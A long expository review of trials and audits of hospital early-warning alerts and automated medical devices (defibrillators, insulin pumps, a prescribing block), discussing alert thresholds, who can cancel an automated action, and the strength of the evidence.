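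The evidence on kidney alerts is much less encouraging. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 hospital patients with a sudden loss of kidney function. Clinicians received an alert about the injury for half of them. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had a worsening injury, needed dialysis or died. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13, which makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely. Staff did respond to the alerts, according to Physician's Weekly, by ordering somewhat more urine and blood tests and recording the diagnosis more often.

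In the two of the six hospitals that were not teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without. If the alerts caused that difference, they led to one extra death for every 14 patients flagged, which is hard to believe because they changed care so little. Chance probably explains much of the difference, as it often does in small subgroups. But the trial randomised those patients like all the others, so it would be wrong to ignore the result. Wilson, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), wondered whether clinicians had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, and said there was no "one clear culprit".

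A sepsis alert can help where a kidney alert does not because antibiotics work better against sepsis when they start early, whereas doctors have no comparable drug for an injured kidney. The kidney alert also repeated what a blood test had already shown. If the response does no good, B is zero, and no threshold can make the alert worthwhile.

That explanation doesn't cover everything. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software read each patient's heart trace and warned the physician if the patient was at high risk of dying. Like the kidney alert, the warning didn't name a treatment, but the trial met its primary outcome. Perhaps doctors look harder for what is wrong when they learn something new about a patient.

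### Patients on either side of the line

All of these trials compare alerting with not alerting. A hospital that already has an alert usually wants to know whether to move the threshold, and it can't work that out from the average benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alerts at a score of 60 or more save 30 lives per 1,000 patients flagged. If all 30 patients had scores above 80, the hospital could raise the threshold to 80 and still save them all.

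Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, measured the benefit of an alert at the score that triggers it. They studied four general medical units at Stanford where staff used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 built into a widely used American record system. According to The Hospitalist, the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. At Stanford, a score of 65 triggered an alert, which came with an agreed procedure for the ward team to follow.

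A patient whose score reaches 64 and one whose score reaches 66 are about equally ill, but only the second gets the alert. A regression discontinuity design uses this cutoff: if outcomes improve abruptly at 65 while everything else about the patients changes smoothly, the alert is the likely cause. Among 9,938 patients, the share who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than expected from the trend below it. The patients' measured characteristics showed no jump at that point.

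Setting a threshold requires this comparison, because moving it slightly affects only the patients close to it. The Stanford alert prevented about one escalation for every ten patients with scores near 65. Patients at 64 would presumably benefit about as much as patients at 66, so the hospital should lower the threshold unless ten extra alerts are a heavier burden than one escalation. It could then repeat the study at the new threshold and keep lowering it until the benefit no longer outweighed the burden.

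The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, or between one escalation prevented per 125 patients and one per 5. Staff might be willing to respond to five extra alerts to prevent one escalation, but not to 125. Few patients in any one hospital are close to the alert threshold, so a usable estimate would probably need data from several hospitals with the same threshold.

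The method also doesn't show how alerts would work at scores far from the threshold. A result at 65 would hardly help Stanford's staff decide whether to alert at 45. The estimate can also be wrong if staff see the score in the record and treat 65 as special for some other reason, such as a local rule about how often to take vital signs.

### Which outcomes count as success

Stanford counted fewer escalations as success, while other hospitals have counted more escalations as success. Stanford's measure included calls to the rapid response team, so a doctor and nurse who dealt with the problem themselves would have lowered the count whether or not the patient was better off. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports on a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients in which the hospital sent some alerts and suppressed others. Patients whose care team received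 the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. Rossetti and colleagues likewise saw the extra transfers to intensive care in their trial as timely rescues.

Each interpretation may be right for its own hospital, since an early visit can make a transfer unnecessary for one patient and lead to an earlier transfer for another. So a count of escalations can't show by itself whether an alert works. Deaths are a better measure, although it matters which deaths researchers count.

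CHARTWatch is a warning system for the general medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where about 7% of patients die or go to intensive care. It sends alerts about high-risk patients to doctors and nurses, who follow a set procedure. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared its first year and a half, from late 2020, with an earlier period. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% fall in unanticipated deaths. The study was not randomised, and the alerts started during a pandemic, so the two periods differ in more than the software.

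The study counted only "unanticipated" deaths. It left out palliative patients, as The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical studies, points out. This makes sense, because an alert isn't meant to prevent the death of someone who has chosen comfort over treatment. But an alert may prompt a doctor to ask a very ill patient what she wants. If she then chooses palliative care, her death no longer counts as unanticipated, and the figures improve even though she has not lived any longer.

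A Boston teaching hospital introduced a rapid response system that relied on each patient's usual doctors and nurses. The odds of an unexpected death fell by 80% after adjustment, while overall mortality did not change significantly. The drop in unexpected deaths may still have been a gain for patients who would otherwise have died during a resuscitation they didn't want. But a hospital that counts that drop as lives saved in B will set its threshold too low.

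### Nurses who check the alert first

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme at the northern California hospitals of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. A model built from 649,418 earlier hospital stays, about 3% of which involved a deterioration, recalculates every ward patient's risk each hour. When a patient's risk passes the threshold, a nurse working remotely reviews the record before contacting the rapid response team at that hospital. The team then assesses the patient and decides on the next step with the patient's physician, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research.

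Kaiser's threshold is easier to examine than the others because it is a probability. The alert fires when the risk of deterioration within 12 hours is 8% or more. If responding prevents one deterioration in five, then by Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula for such scores, a threshold of 8% implies that one deterioration is as bad as about 62 needless responses. Kaiser's managers could ask their staff whether that ratio seems right, but a hospital can't make the same check on a threshold that is a score of 60 or 65.

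Kaiser tested the system at two hospitals from 2013 and introduced it at the other 19 between 2016 and 2019. Because the start was staggered, patients who reached the alert threshold in hospitals with the system could be compared with patients who reached it in hospitals still waiting for it. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died in hospitals with the system and 20.4% in hospitals without it. Fewer patients were admitted to intensive care with the system (17.7% against 20.9%), and the average stay was 6.7 days instead of 7.5. Patients with an alert were also less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, so some alerts probably led to conversations about what the patient wanted.

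This was a roll-out, not a randomised trial. The researchers adjusted for age, severity of illness and other conditions, but the hospitals that started early may have differed from the late ones in unrecorded ways. The study is still stronger than a before-and-after study at one hospital because the comparison was large and the groups overlapped in time.

Having a remote nurse review each alert is a form of asking first, but the person asked is a colleague instead of the patient. In an invented example, 15 of 100 alerts are real. The nurse reads all 100 records and dismisses 50 false alarms, but also one real emergency. The team now makes 49 visits, 14 of them to patients in real danger, so the share of worthwhile visits rises from 15% to 29%. Reading a record takes the nurse a few minutes and disturbs nobody on the ward. A hospital with such a nurse can therefore set a lower threshold for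 the software, as long as her review is quick and she rarely dismisses a real emergency.

A remote nurse also has to be on duty all night, every night. A large health system can share a few remote nurses among 21 hospitals, but a small hospital on its own would have to pay for the same cover by itself.

### Alerts straight to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, left out that step. It uses the same Epic index as Stanford, with a threshold of 60, and texts the rapid response team directly with the main reason for the alert. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group alerts the team rather than the attending doctor or bedside nurse to spare ward staff administrative work and prevent delays. It settled on its three risk bands after checking how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, so, like the Royal College of Physicians, it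 did not put a value on the harm of missing a patient.

Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that rules in the software block the text to the rapid response team if the patient is receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The comfort-care rule respects a choice the patient has made, while the other rules only prevent duplicates.

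Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the alerts began, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays in which staff activated the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5% (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which suggests that the response team's extra visits did not fill up the intensive care units.

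A fall of 4.5 percentage points in mortality means one fewer death for every 22 high-risk patients. Part of the fall comes from differences between the patients in the two periods. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk. The adjusted reduction equals about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while 12.2 more stays per 100 included a team activation. For the extra activations alone to explain that reduction, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life.

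The benefit was too large for a response team to have produced alone. Some of it could have come from earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway, but the rest must have another source. The hospitals also trained their staff, clinicians became more aware of deterioration, and alerts appeared in the electronic record as well as by text. The researchers credit all of these together. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

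A staggered start can separate a programme's effect from other changes over time. If deaths fall at one hospital in May and at another in November, each time just after the programme begins, a mild winter or the end of a Covid wave is a poor explanation. But a staggered start can't separate the effects of parts of the programme that begin together. If each hospital starts its training and its texts on the same day, a fall in deaths could be due to the training, the texts or both.

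The New Jersey roll-out wasn't very staggered either. The group ran a pilot at its main hospital in May 2023, added three more hospitals later that year and switched on the alerts at the rest in March 2024. That left no hospitals without the alerts to compare with the last and largest wave. The group was also finishing its move to the Epic record system during those months, and a new record system can change both how staff work and which readings go into the score.

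Another problem with counting only high-risk patients is that the programme itself can change who they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients pass 60 before the alerts and 231 of them die. Newly trained staff may then take vital signs more often and catch brief peaks that they used to miss. If this adds 240 milder patients, of whom 12 die, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 19.6% although nobody has lived longer. Risk adjustment would remove at least part of this effect, and counting deaths among all admissions would avoid it. Six months after the last wave, the group reported a 15% fall in inpatient mortality, or about 100 lives, but that early figure lacked the later study's adjustments.

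### Score, threshold, routing and staff

The table sets the main studies side by side. All figures give the result with the alert first.

| Study | Who received the alert | Threshold | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossetti and colleagues | Ward team, as an icon | Colour bands, no set response | 74 units, randomised | Deaths 0.55% v 0.95% | Leaves out deaths after a transfer or sepsis |
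| Arabi and colleagues | Nurse and physician | 2 of 3 signs | 45 wards, random order | Significantly fewer deaths | Pandemic; training |
| Wilson and colleagues | Treating clinicians | Diagnosis of kidney injury | 6,030 patients, randomised | Worse injury, dialysis or death 21.3% v 20.9% | Unexplained deaths in two hospitals |
| Gallo and colleagues | Ward team | 65 out of 100 | Patients just above and below 65 | Escalations 10.4 points lower | Very wide interval |
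| Verma and colleagues | Doctors and nurses | High-risk group | Earlier period | Unanticipated deaths down 26% | No randomisation; pandemic |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then response team | 8% risk in 12 hours | Hospitals still waiting | Deaths 15.8% v 20.4% | No randomisation |
| RWJBarnabas Health | Response team | 60 out of 100 | Before and after | Deaths 18.6% v 23.1% | Training and other alerts |

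The last two rows can't show whether remote nurses add anything over direct texts. Deaths were 4.6 points lower with Kaiser's remote nurses and 4.5 points lower with New Jersey's direct texts, but Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days of an alert and New Jersey counted deaths in hospital. The scores, thresholds and patients were different too. Direct texts might have done worse at Kaiser, where the model and threshold were chosen with a nurse's review in mind, or they might have done just as well and saved the nurses' salaries.

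Stanford and New Jersey used the same score. Stanford alerted the ward at 65, New Jersey alerted the response team at 60, and both reported good results. Because they differed in both the threshold and who received the alert, and measured different outcomes, nobody can tell which choice mattered or whether either hospital would gain by copying the other.

The randomised trials give the best evidence that an alert to the ward team can reduce deaths, but they have a similar gap because each tested one rule with one procedure. The trial in Saudi Arabia did not include wards where the alert required three signs instead of two, or wards where staff had the training but no alert. Including wards with training alone would have been the easiest way to find out what the software added.

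Hospitals could fill these gaps by randomly assigning each ward a threshold of 60 or 65 and, separately, randomly assigning whether its alerts go to the ward or to the response team. Every patient would then provide data on both questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 high-risk patients in each group being compared, and somewhat more because patients on the same ward resemble one another. These numbers are large, but a big hospital group could reach them, since the New Jersey study included 23,132 patients.

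The staff are harder to randomise. An unnecessary text may only mean a short walk for a response team with time to spare, but a team already handling two emergencies may leave someone in danger to answer it. RWJBarnabas tried its alerts at hospitals with differently composed teams before the general roll-out, but its overall figures don't show how much the composition mattered. The deaths in Wilson's two non-teaching hospitals, if they weren't due to chance, might also be partly related to staffing, since teaching hospitals have more junior doctors available to investigate an alert and question a hasty treatment.

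Staff also decided which alerts to act on. After the texts began in New Jersey, 62.5% of high-risk stays still had no recorded activation of the response team. Some of those patients were already receiving intensive care or had chosen comfort care. For others, someone presumably checked the record or the patient and decided a full response wasn't necessary. The fall in deaths therefore came from software that alerted a team automatically and a team that, unlike the one in Seoul, could decide not to respond.

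## Trials of devices and software that act on their own

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of a person at risk of a deadly heart rhythm. It monitors each heartbeat through a wire and, with no response team to call, delivers an electric shock itself if the rhythm becomes dangerous. The patient agreed to the implant, perhaps years earlier, but neither she nor her doctor approves each shock. Researchers have randomised patients with these devices to different thresholds for acting, which none of the hospital alert trials did.

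### Defibrillators that act less often

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that a defibrillator acts when the heart beats faster than a programmed rate for longer than a programmed time. The device targets ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the main pumping chambers that can turn into fibrillation, where the heart quivers and pumps no blood. At 200 beats a minute the beats are 0.3 seconds apart, so a rule that requires 30 of the last 40 gaps to be that short takes about 9 seconds to trigger treatment. Further checks are meant to exclude fast rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers and are seldom fatal. Many devices first try pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses, and give a shock only if that fails. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of the evidence on defibrillators (De Sensi, Baratta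 and Limbruno, 2026), reports that pacing ends about three-quarters of tachycardias between 188 and 250 beats a minute.

Doctors used to set implantable defibrillators to treat at low heart rates and after short delays. They accepted the extra shocks because they thought only fast treatment would prevent sudden death, as *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012. One group had the conventional settings, in the second the device treated only rhythms above 200 beats a minute, and in the third it waited longer before treating.

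With the higher rate threshold, the risk of needless treatment was 79% lower than with conventional settings, and the risk of death was 55% lower. The longer delay also greatly reduced needless treatment, but the evidence that it reduced deaths was weaker.

The patients with the new settings also received fewer "appropriate" treatments, those given when the device has correctly identified a ventricular tachycardia, yet they came to no extra harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) infers that many of the slower tachycardias would have ended by themselves. A later analysis of the trial, which De Sensi and colleagues describe, supports this. With a longer delay, many arrhythmias stopped before the device acted, those that persisted were still treated, and fainting and deaths did not increase. So even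 when an alarm counts as true in the positive predictive value, the patient may need no treatment.

That explains why treating less did no harm, but not why fewer people died. The treatment itself may be dangerous. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a 2024 review, cites a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients in which arrhythmias ended by a shock were associated with a 20% rise in mortality, while those ended by pacing were not. A shock can injure heart muscle, but failing hearts also need more shocks, so this comparison can't show whether the shocks raised mortality. The American College of Cardiology also suspected pacing, although the pooled analysis didn't link it to higher mortality. Rhythms that end by themselves lower B and harmful treatment raises C, so both raise the threshold.

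The College called the results "hypothesis generating", which was fair for one surprising trial, but more trials followed. ADVANCE III compared a rule that needed 18 of 24 short gaps between heartbeats with one that needed 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, those rules take about 5 and 9 seconds, and the longer wait cut treatments by 37% without increasing fainting. Meta-analyses of the trials of longer detection times found fewer deaths and no more fainting. This is good evidence that waiting longer is better, though the true reduction in deaths may well be smaller than 55%.

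An international group of heart-rhythm societies used these results in a 2015 consensus statement that recommended settings for each manufacturer's devices. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, a study from September 2026, describes one hospital's current settings, in which the delay depends on how long the patient can safely wait. The device only records when the heart rate is between 170 and 200 beats a minute. It acts after about 9 seconds when the rate is above 200. Above 250, when the circulation may fail, it decides based on the last eight beats, which takes about 2 seconds.

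Waiting can also harm patients. In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised doctors to wait for certainty and accepted that this would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". The 2024 review mentions patients whose slow, untreated tachycardia was discovered only when they developed worsening heart failure or acute liver failure. By 2019, reports of bad outcomes under the recommended settings had led the societies to revise those settings.

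Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, point out that these reports are lopsided. A patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never finds out, but when a device fails to treat a deadly rhythm, it records the event in detail. They still hold that randomised trials and large registries should count for more than anecdotes. Anyone who raises a monitor's threshold should expect the same pressure to lower it again, because each missed emergency can be traced to a particular person and date.

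### Insulin pumps that stop by themselves

MADIT-RIT varied the threshold of a device that already had permission to act, whereas a trial of insulin pumps varied whether the device could act on its own. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live, but too much lowers their blood glucose, which at night can lead to a seizure or coma before they wake. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports on ASPIRE In-Home, which randomised 247 people who had repeated low readings at night. Everyone had a pump and a glucose sensor. For 121 people, the pump also stopped delivering insulin when the sensor read 70 mg/dl or less.

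The pump can suspend insulin without the user's confirmation. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the problem in children, describes the sequence: an alarm sounds, and if the user doesn't respond, the pump stops the insulin for up to two hours and then restarts it at the usual rate. A user who is awake can eat something and restart the pump.

Over three months, people with automatic suspension had 1.5 low-glucose events a week at night, against 2.2 in the control group. A measure that combines how low the glucose went and for how long fell by 37.5%. The largest drop, 57%, was in the share of night-time readings below 50 mg/dl, where low glucose is most dangerous. Average glucose control did not get worse. Four people in the control group had a severe episode, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and nobody with automatic suspension did. This difference is consistent with the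 other results, but four cases are too few to rely on.

The pump stopped about twice a day per person. Half of all suspensions, day and night, lasted less than a minute and a half, probably because someone heard the alarm and restarted the pump. At night the median was 12 minutes, and a fifth ran for the full two hours. Of the 121 people, 111 had at least one night-time suspension that ran the full two hours, and on those nights an alarm alone would probably have failed.

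They also show that a needless suspension does little harm. After two hours without insulin, average glucose was 93 mg/dl, and only 2% of readings were above 200. A third were still below 70, since stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body. Two hours after the pump restarted, 26% of readings were above 200, which is undesirable but rarely an emergency. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, the dangerous build-up of acids that follows a long lack of insulin. Three people with automatic suspension had severe high glucose with raised ketones, compared with none in the control group, and the researchers attributed this to faulty infusion sets.

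The same sensor triggered the suspensions and measured the results, with no independent blood test. Falsely low readings would have occurred in both groups, so they probably make the size of the effect less certain but don't account for the effect itself. Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis. The finding doesn't rest on this trial alone, though. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* (2023), a systematic review, found ten randomised trials of pumps that suspend insulin at a low reading or before an expected one, but manufacturers funded or supplied most of the research.

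Pumps that predict a low reading act earlier. One model stops the insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dl of the user's lower limit and is predicted to come within 20 mg/dl of that limit in half an hour. Newer systems also adjust the background dose to bring glucose towards a target. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a randomised trial from December 2025, used a target of 120 mg/dl, and the investigators recommended alerts at 70 and 300 mg/dl.

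Letting a pump adjust the dose is more dangerous than letting it only stop insulin, because a pump can later give insulin it withheld by mistake but cannot remove insulin it has already given. ASPIRE is therefore good evidence for letting software stop a drug that is causing harm, but much weaker evidence for letting it give more.

### A button that holds off the shock

Patients who are at high risk for only a few months, for example after a heart attack that has weakened the heart, can wear a defibrillator in a vest instead of having one implanted. The vest sounds an alarm before it gives a shock, and a conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing two buttons. By default, the most widely used model, the LifeVest, shocks after 60 seconds for a rhythm of at least 150 beats a minute, and after 25 seconds for one of at least 200.

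A wearable cardioverter-defibrillator checks in with the patient and treats silence as a sign of collapse. Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018), in *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*, tested the device in the VEST trial, which assigned 1,524 patients to it and 778 to ordinary care for 90 days. All had given written consent.

The vests produced 57,451 alarms. A person who wore the vest continuously had an 11% chance of at least one alarm on an average day, and nearly a tenth of the device group had more than 100 in three months. Half of the alarms lasted 7 seconds or less. Only 29 people in the device group received a shock, about one for every 2,000 alarms. Of these, 20 were shocked appropriately and 9 (0.6% of the patients) needlessly. Another 69 held off a shock by pressing the buttons. Because the vest waited and asked the wearer before acting, nearly all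 the false alarms ended without a shock.

De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 patients, 22 of whom used the vest's button to hold off a total of 47 shocks. Of those shocks, 24 were for sustained ventricular tachycardia that the vest had correctly identified. The wearers were awake and still had a working circulation, so an immediate shock was probably unnecessary. The button therefore indicates whether the wearer is conscious, which the heart trace does not.

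People can press the button when they shouldn't. In VEST, 69 people held off a shock. Three of them received an appropriate shock within minutes and died, and a fourth died twelve hours after an appropriate shock. Nobody can tell whether an earlier shock would have saved them. The vest could still deliver those shocks because pressing the button only postpones treatment. A check-in that closes permanently after one press would have left them without help.

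Not pressing the button is also a less reliable sign of unconsciousness than the design assumes. *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators* (Ringquist, Bianco and Tung, 2026) covers 676 Americans who received an appropriate shock from a LifeVest. The records show that 317 lost consciousness and 175 used the button, so at least 184 people (27%) did neither. Some of them may have been asleep, some may have wanted the shock, and the records may have missed some fainting. But a designer can't assume that everyone who fails to respond is unconscious.

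Ringquist and colleagues use the same data to argue for a low threshold. Of the shocks they studied, 15% were for rhythms between 150 and 170 beats a minute, and 30% of those patients lost consciousness. A rival vest starts at 170 by default and could have missed or delayed these treatments. However, the study included only people who had received an appropriate shock, so it could not measure how many needless shocks and alarms a threshold of 150 causes. Two of its three authors work for the LifeVest's maker. MADIT-RIT also gives reason not to assume that every appropriate shock was necessary. The best argument for the lower threshold is the button, because prompting a conscious person to respond does far less harm than shocking her, and an implanted device can't give that prompt.

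VEST did not show that the vest prevents deaths from arrhythmia, which is its purpose. These deaths occurred in 1.6% of the device group and 2.4% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths from all causes were 3.1% against 4.9%, but that difference is no longer statistically significant after most corrections for testing several outcomes.

One reason is that people took the vest off. Only 12 of the 48 people in the device group who died were wearing it. *Impact of Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Compliance on Outcomes in the VEST Trial* (Olgin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that 34% of the group wore it for a median of zero hours a day, while 53% wore it for at least 22. Within a month, 30% had stopped for good. People were more likely to stop in the week after a shock, whether or not the shock was needed. Alarms did not make stopping more likely.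 People who had more of them wore the vest longer, perhaps only because the vest has to be on to sound an alarm. In a smaller study, *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2024), false alarms did not reduce average wearing time either, but two of the ten patients who gave up early did so because of them.

The 2020 analysis does not establish that the vest works for those who wear it. When the researchers followed people only until they stopped wearing the vest, the vest group's risk of death was 75% lower than the control group's. But deaths the researchers did not class as sudden were 91% lower, while deaths from arrhythmias were 62% lower. A defibrillator can't prevent most deaths from a failing heart or an infection. People who keep wearing an uncomfortable vest probably also take their medicines, and people who are dying may take it off. The researchers adjusted for several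 such differences in a related analysis without much change in the result, and they note that causes of death are hard to classify. Even so, the larger reduction in deaths not classed as sudden is a sign that the groups were not comparable.

Patients in ordinary practice wear the vest much more. In a German study of 19,598 patients, median use was over 23 hours a day, and 0.5% received a needless shock. But that study had no control group, and no researcher had told its patients that the vest might not help. De Sensi and colleagues report that current guidelines recommend against routine use soon after a heart attack but allow it for selected high-risk patients.

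Even a shock that works may not save the patient. In VEST, appropriate shocks restored a normal rhythm in all 20 people who received them, but 6 of those people died within the 90 days. In an earlier trial, implanting defibrillators in people who had recently had a heart attack cut arrhythmia deaths from 29 to 12 but did not reduce deaths overall.

### A prescription the computer blocks

Software can also act by preventing a person from acting. Warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, is much more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber when someone ordered both drugs, but some prescribers continued anyway. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues replaced the call with a near-hard stop for half of almost 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior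 doctors.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe how the system blocked the order and displayed a window stating that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". The prescriber could get past the block only by phoning the pharmacy or by typing in that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. Prescribers used the second option only seven times.

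The block changed behaviour far more than the phone call. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group, where the software logged the same combinations silently. The effect was strongest in the first three months, then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

Four patients got a drug they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it for prevention. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one for a day and one for three. The alerts in that group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure the block would work that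 it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it.

The board's decision is hard to judge because it had to weigh four visible delays against an unknown number of bleeds that the block might have prevented. The trial counted reordered prescriptions, not bleeding, and Strom and Schinnar say that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. Stiles and colleagues' point about defibrillators also applies here, since a bleed that never happens isn't recorded in the notes. But the board could not assume a benefit, and one affected patient in 13 is a lot for a safety measure. According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

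A different design might have kept most of the benefit. A phone call was enough to reverse the block, but it stayed in place until someone noticed that a patient was missing a drug. The insulin pump, by contrast, restarts after two hours whether or not anyone is awake. If the prescribing software had alerted a pharmacist to every blocked order left unresolved for, say, an hour, a three-day delay would have been much less likely.

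### Time, consent and the power to cancel

| | Implanted defibrillator | Insulin pump in ASPIRE | Wearable defibrillator | Prescribing block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Pacing or a shock | Stops insulin | A shock | Refuses an order |
| **Delay before acting** | About 2 to 9 seconds | An alarm | 25 or 60 seconds | None |
| **Who agreed beforehand** | The patient, at the implant | The user | The patient | The hospital |
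| **Who can cancel** | Nobody, during an episode | The user | The wearer, if conscious | The prescriber, mainly through a pharmacist |
| **How it ends** | Nobody can undo a shock | Insulin restarts within two hours | Nobody can undo a shock | When someone intervenes |

The case for acting alone is strongest for the defibrillators, although their action is the least reversible. Fibrillation kills within minutes, and the patient can't respond. A patient who needs an antibiotic usually has hours, so a pharmacist could review the order first. No emergency justified letting the software skip that review, even though its action seemed the mildest of the four.

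A device can act on weaker evidence when its user can cancel or reverse the action. The pump could stop twice a day because its users could restart it at once, and the vest can sound thousands of alarms because few of them end in a shock. Patients can't cancel a shock from an implanted defibrillator, so the only way to spare them needless shocks is to require stronger evidence before the device acts. None of these trials randomised people to devices with or without a cancel button, or to a 30-second or 60-second countdown, so the best length for a check-in is still largely guesswork.

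Advance consent to a device can also leave the choice of threshold to someone else. A patient who accepts a defibrillator agrees to shocks in general, but a doctor chooses whether they start at 170 or 200 beats a minute, and such choices affected survival in MADIT-RIT. In ASPIRE, patients could have the pump's threshold set anywhere between 70 and 90 mg/dl, but 97% of suspensions happened at the initial setting of 70. Even when patients are offered a choice, whoever sets the default may therefore decide the threshold for almost all of them.

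Withdrawing consent is easiest with the vest, because the wearer only has to take it off. A patient with an implant needs someone to reprogram it, for instance to switch off the shocks near the end of life.

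## Audits of deployed warning scores: how often they are right

A hospital that installs a warning score rarely has a trial of the threshold it chose, so it relies on an audit to learn how often the alerts would be right for its own patients. Doctors programming a defibrillator, by contrast, can use settings that trials have tested.

Auditors recalculate the score at each point in past patients' stays, using only what staff had entered by then, or run the software silently on current patients. They decide what counts as an emergency, pick a threshold, and count the patients whose score reached it before an emergency (catches), those who had an emergency without reaching it (misses), and those who reached it but had no emergency (false alerts). Then they repeat the count at other thresholds.

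### What a threshold means for a ward

Edelson and colleagues published such counts for the Epic Deterioration Index, the score that Stanford and the New Jersey hospitals used. As a rough estimate from their figures, a 30-bed ward would admit about 7.5 patients a day, given the median stay of four days at Yale, and about 10 patients a month would die on the ward or move to intensive care.

| 30-bed ward | Alert at 41 | Alert at 54 |
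|---|---|---|
| Patients with a first alert, per day | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Alerts per day if they repeat every 8 hours | 8 | 1.6 |
| Deteriorations caught, per month | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Deteriorations missed, per month | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| **Sensitivity** | **82%** | **54%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **11%** | **24%** |
| Median warning | 31 hours | 1 hour |

Raising the threshold from 41 to 54 results in about 18 fewer first alerts for each additional missed deterioration. It also removes most of the warning time, since half of all deteriorations would come with an hour's notice or less. At 65, Stanford's threshold, the index would have caught only 30% of the deteriorations at Yale, so a response triggered at that level would not reach most of these patients, however effective it was.

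### Six scores on the same patients

The Yale study compared the Epic index with five other scores. Two, eCART and the Rothman Index, are commercial products that need a computer, like the Epic index. The other three are NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS, an older paper score. The researchers set each score's upper threshold so that, on single readings, it gave about as few false alerts as a NEWS of 7. The table counts whole stays instead of single readings.

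| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76% | 27% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67% | 22% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2, 8 | 13.9% | 65% | 22% | 6 hours |
| MEWS, 4 | 16.7% | 65% | 18% | 5 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 10.5% | 54% | 24% | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index, 24 | 8.0% | 47% | 27% | 0 hours |

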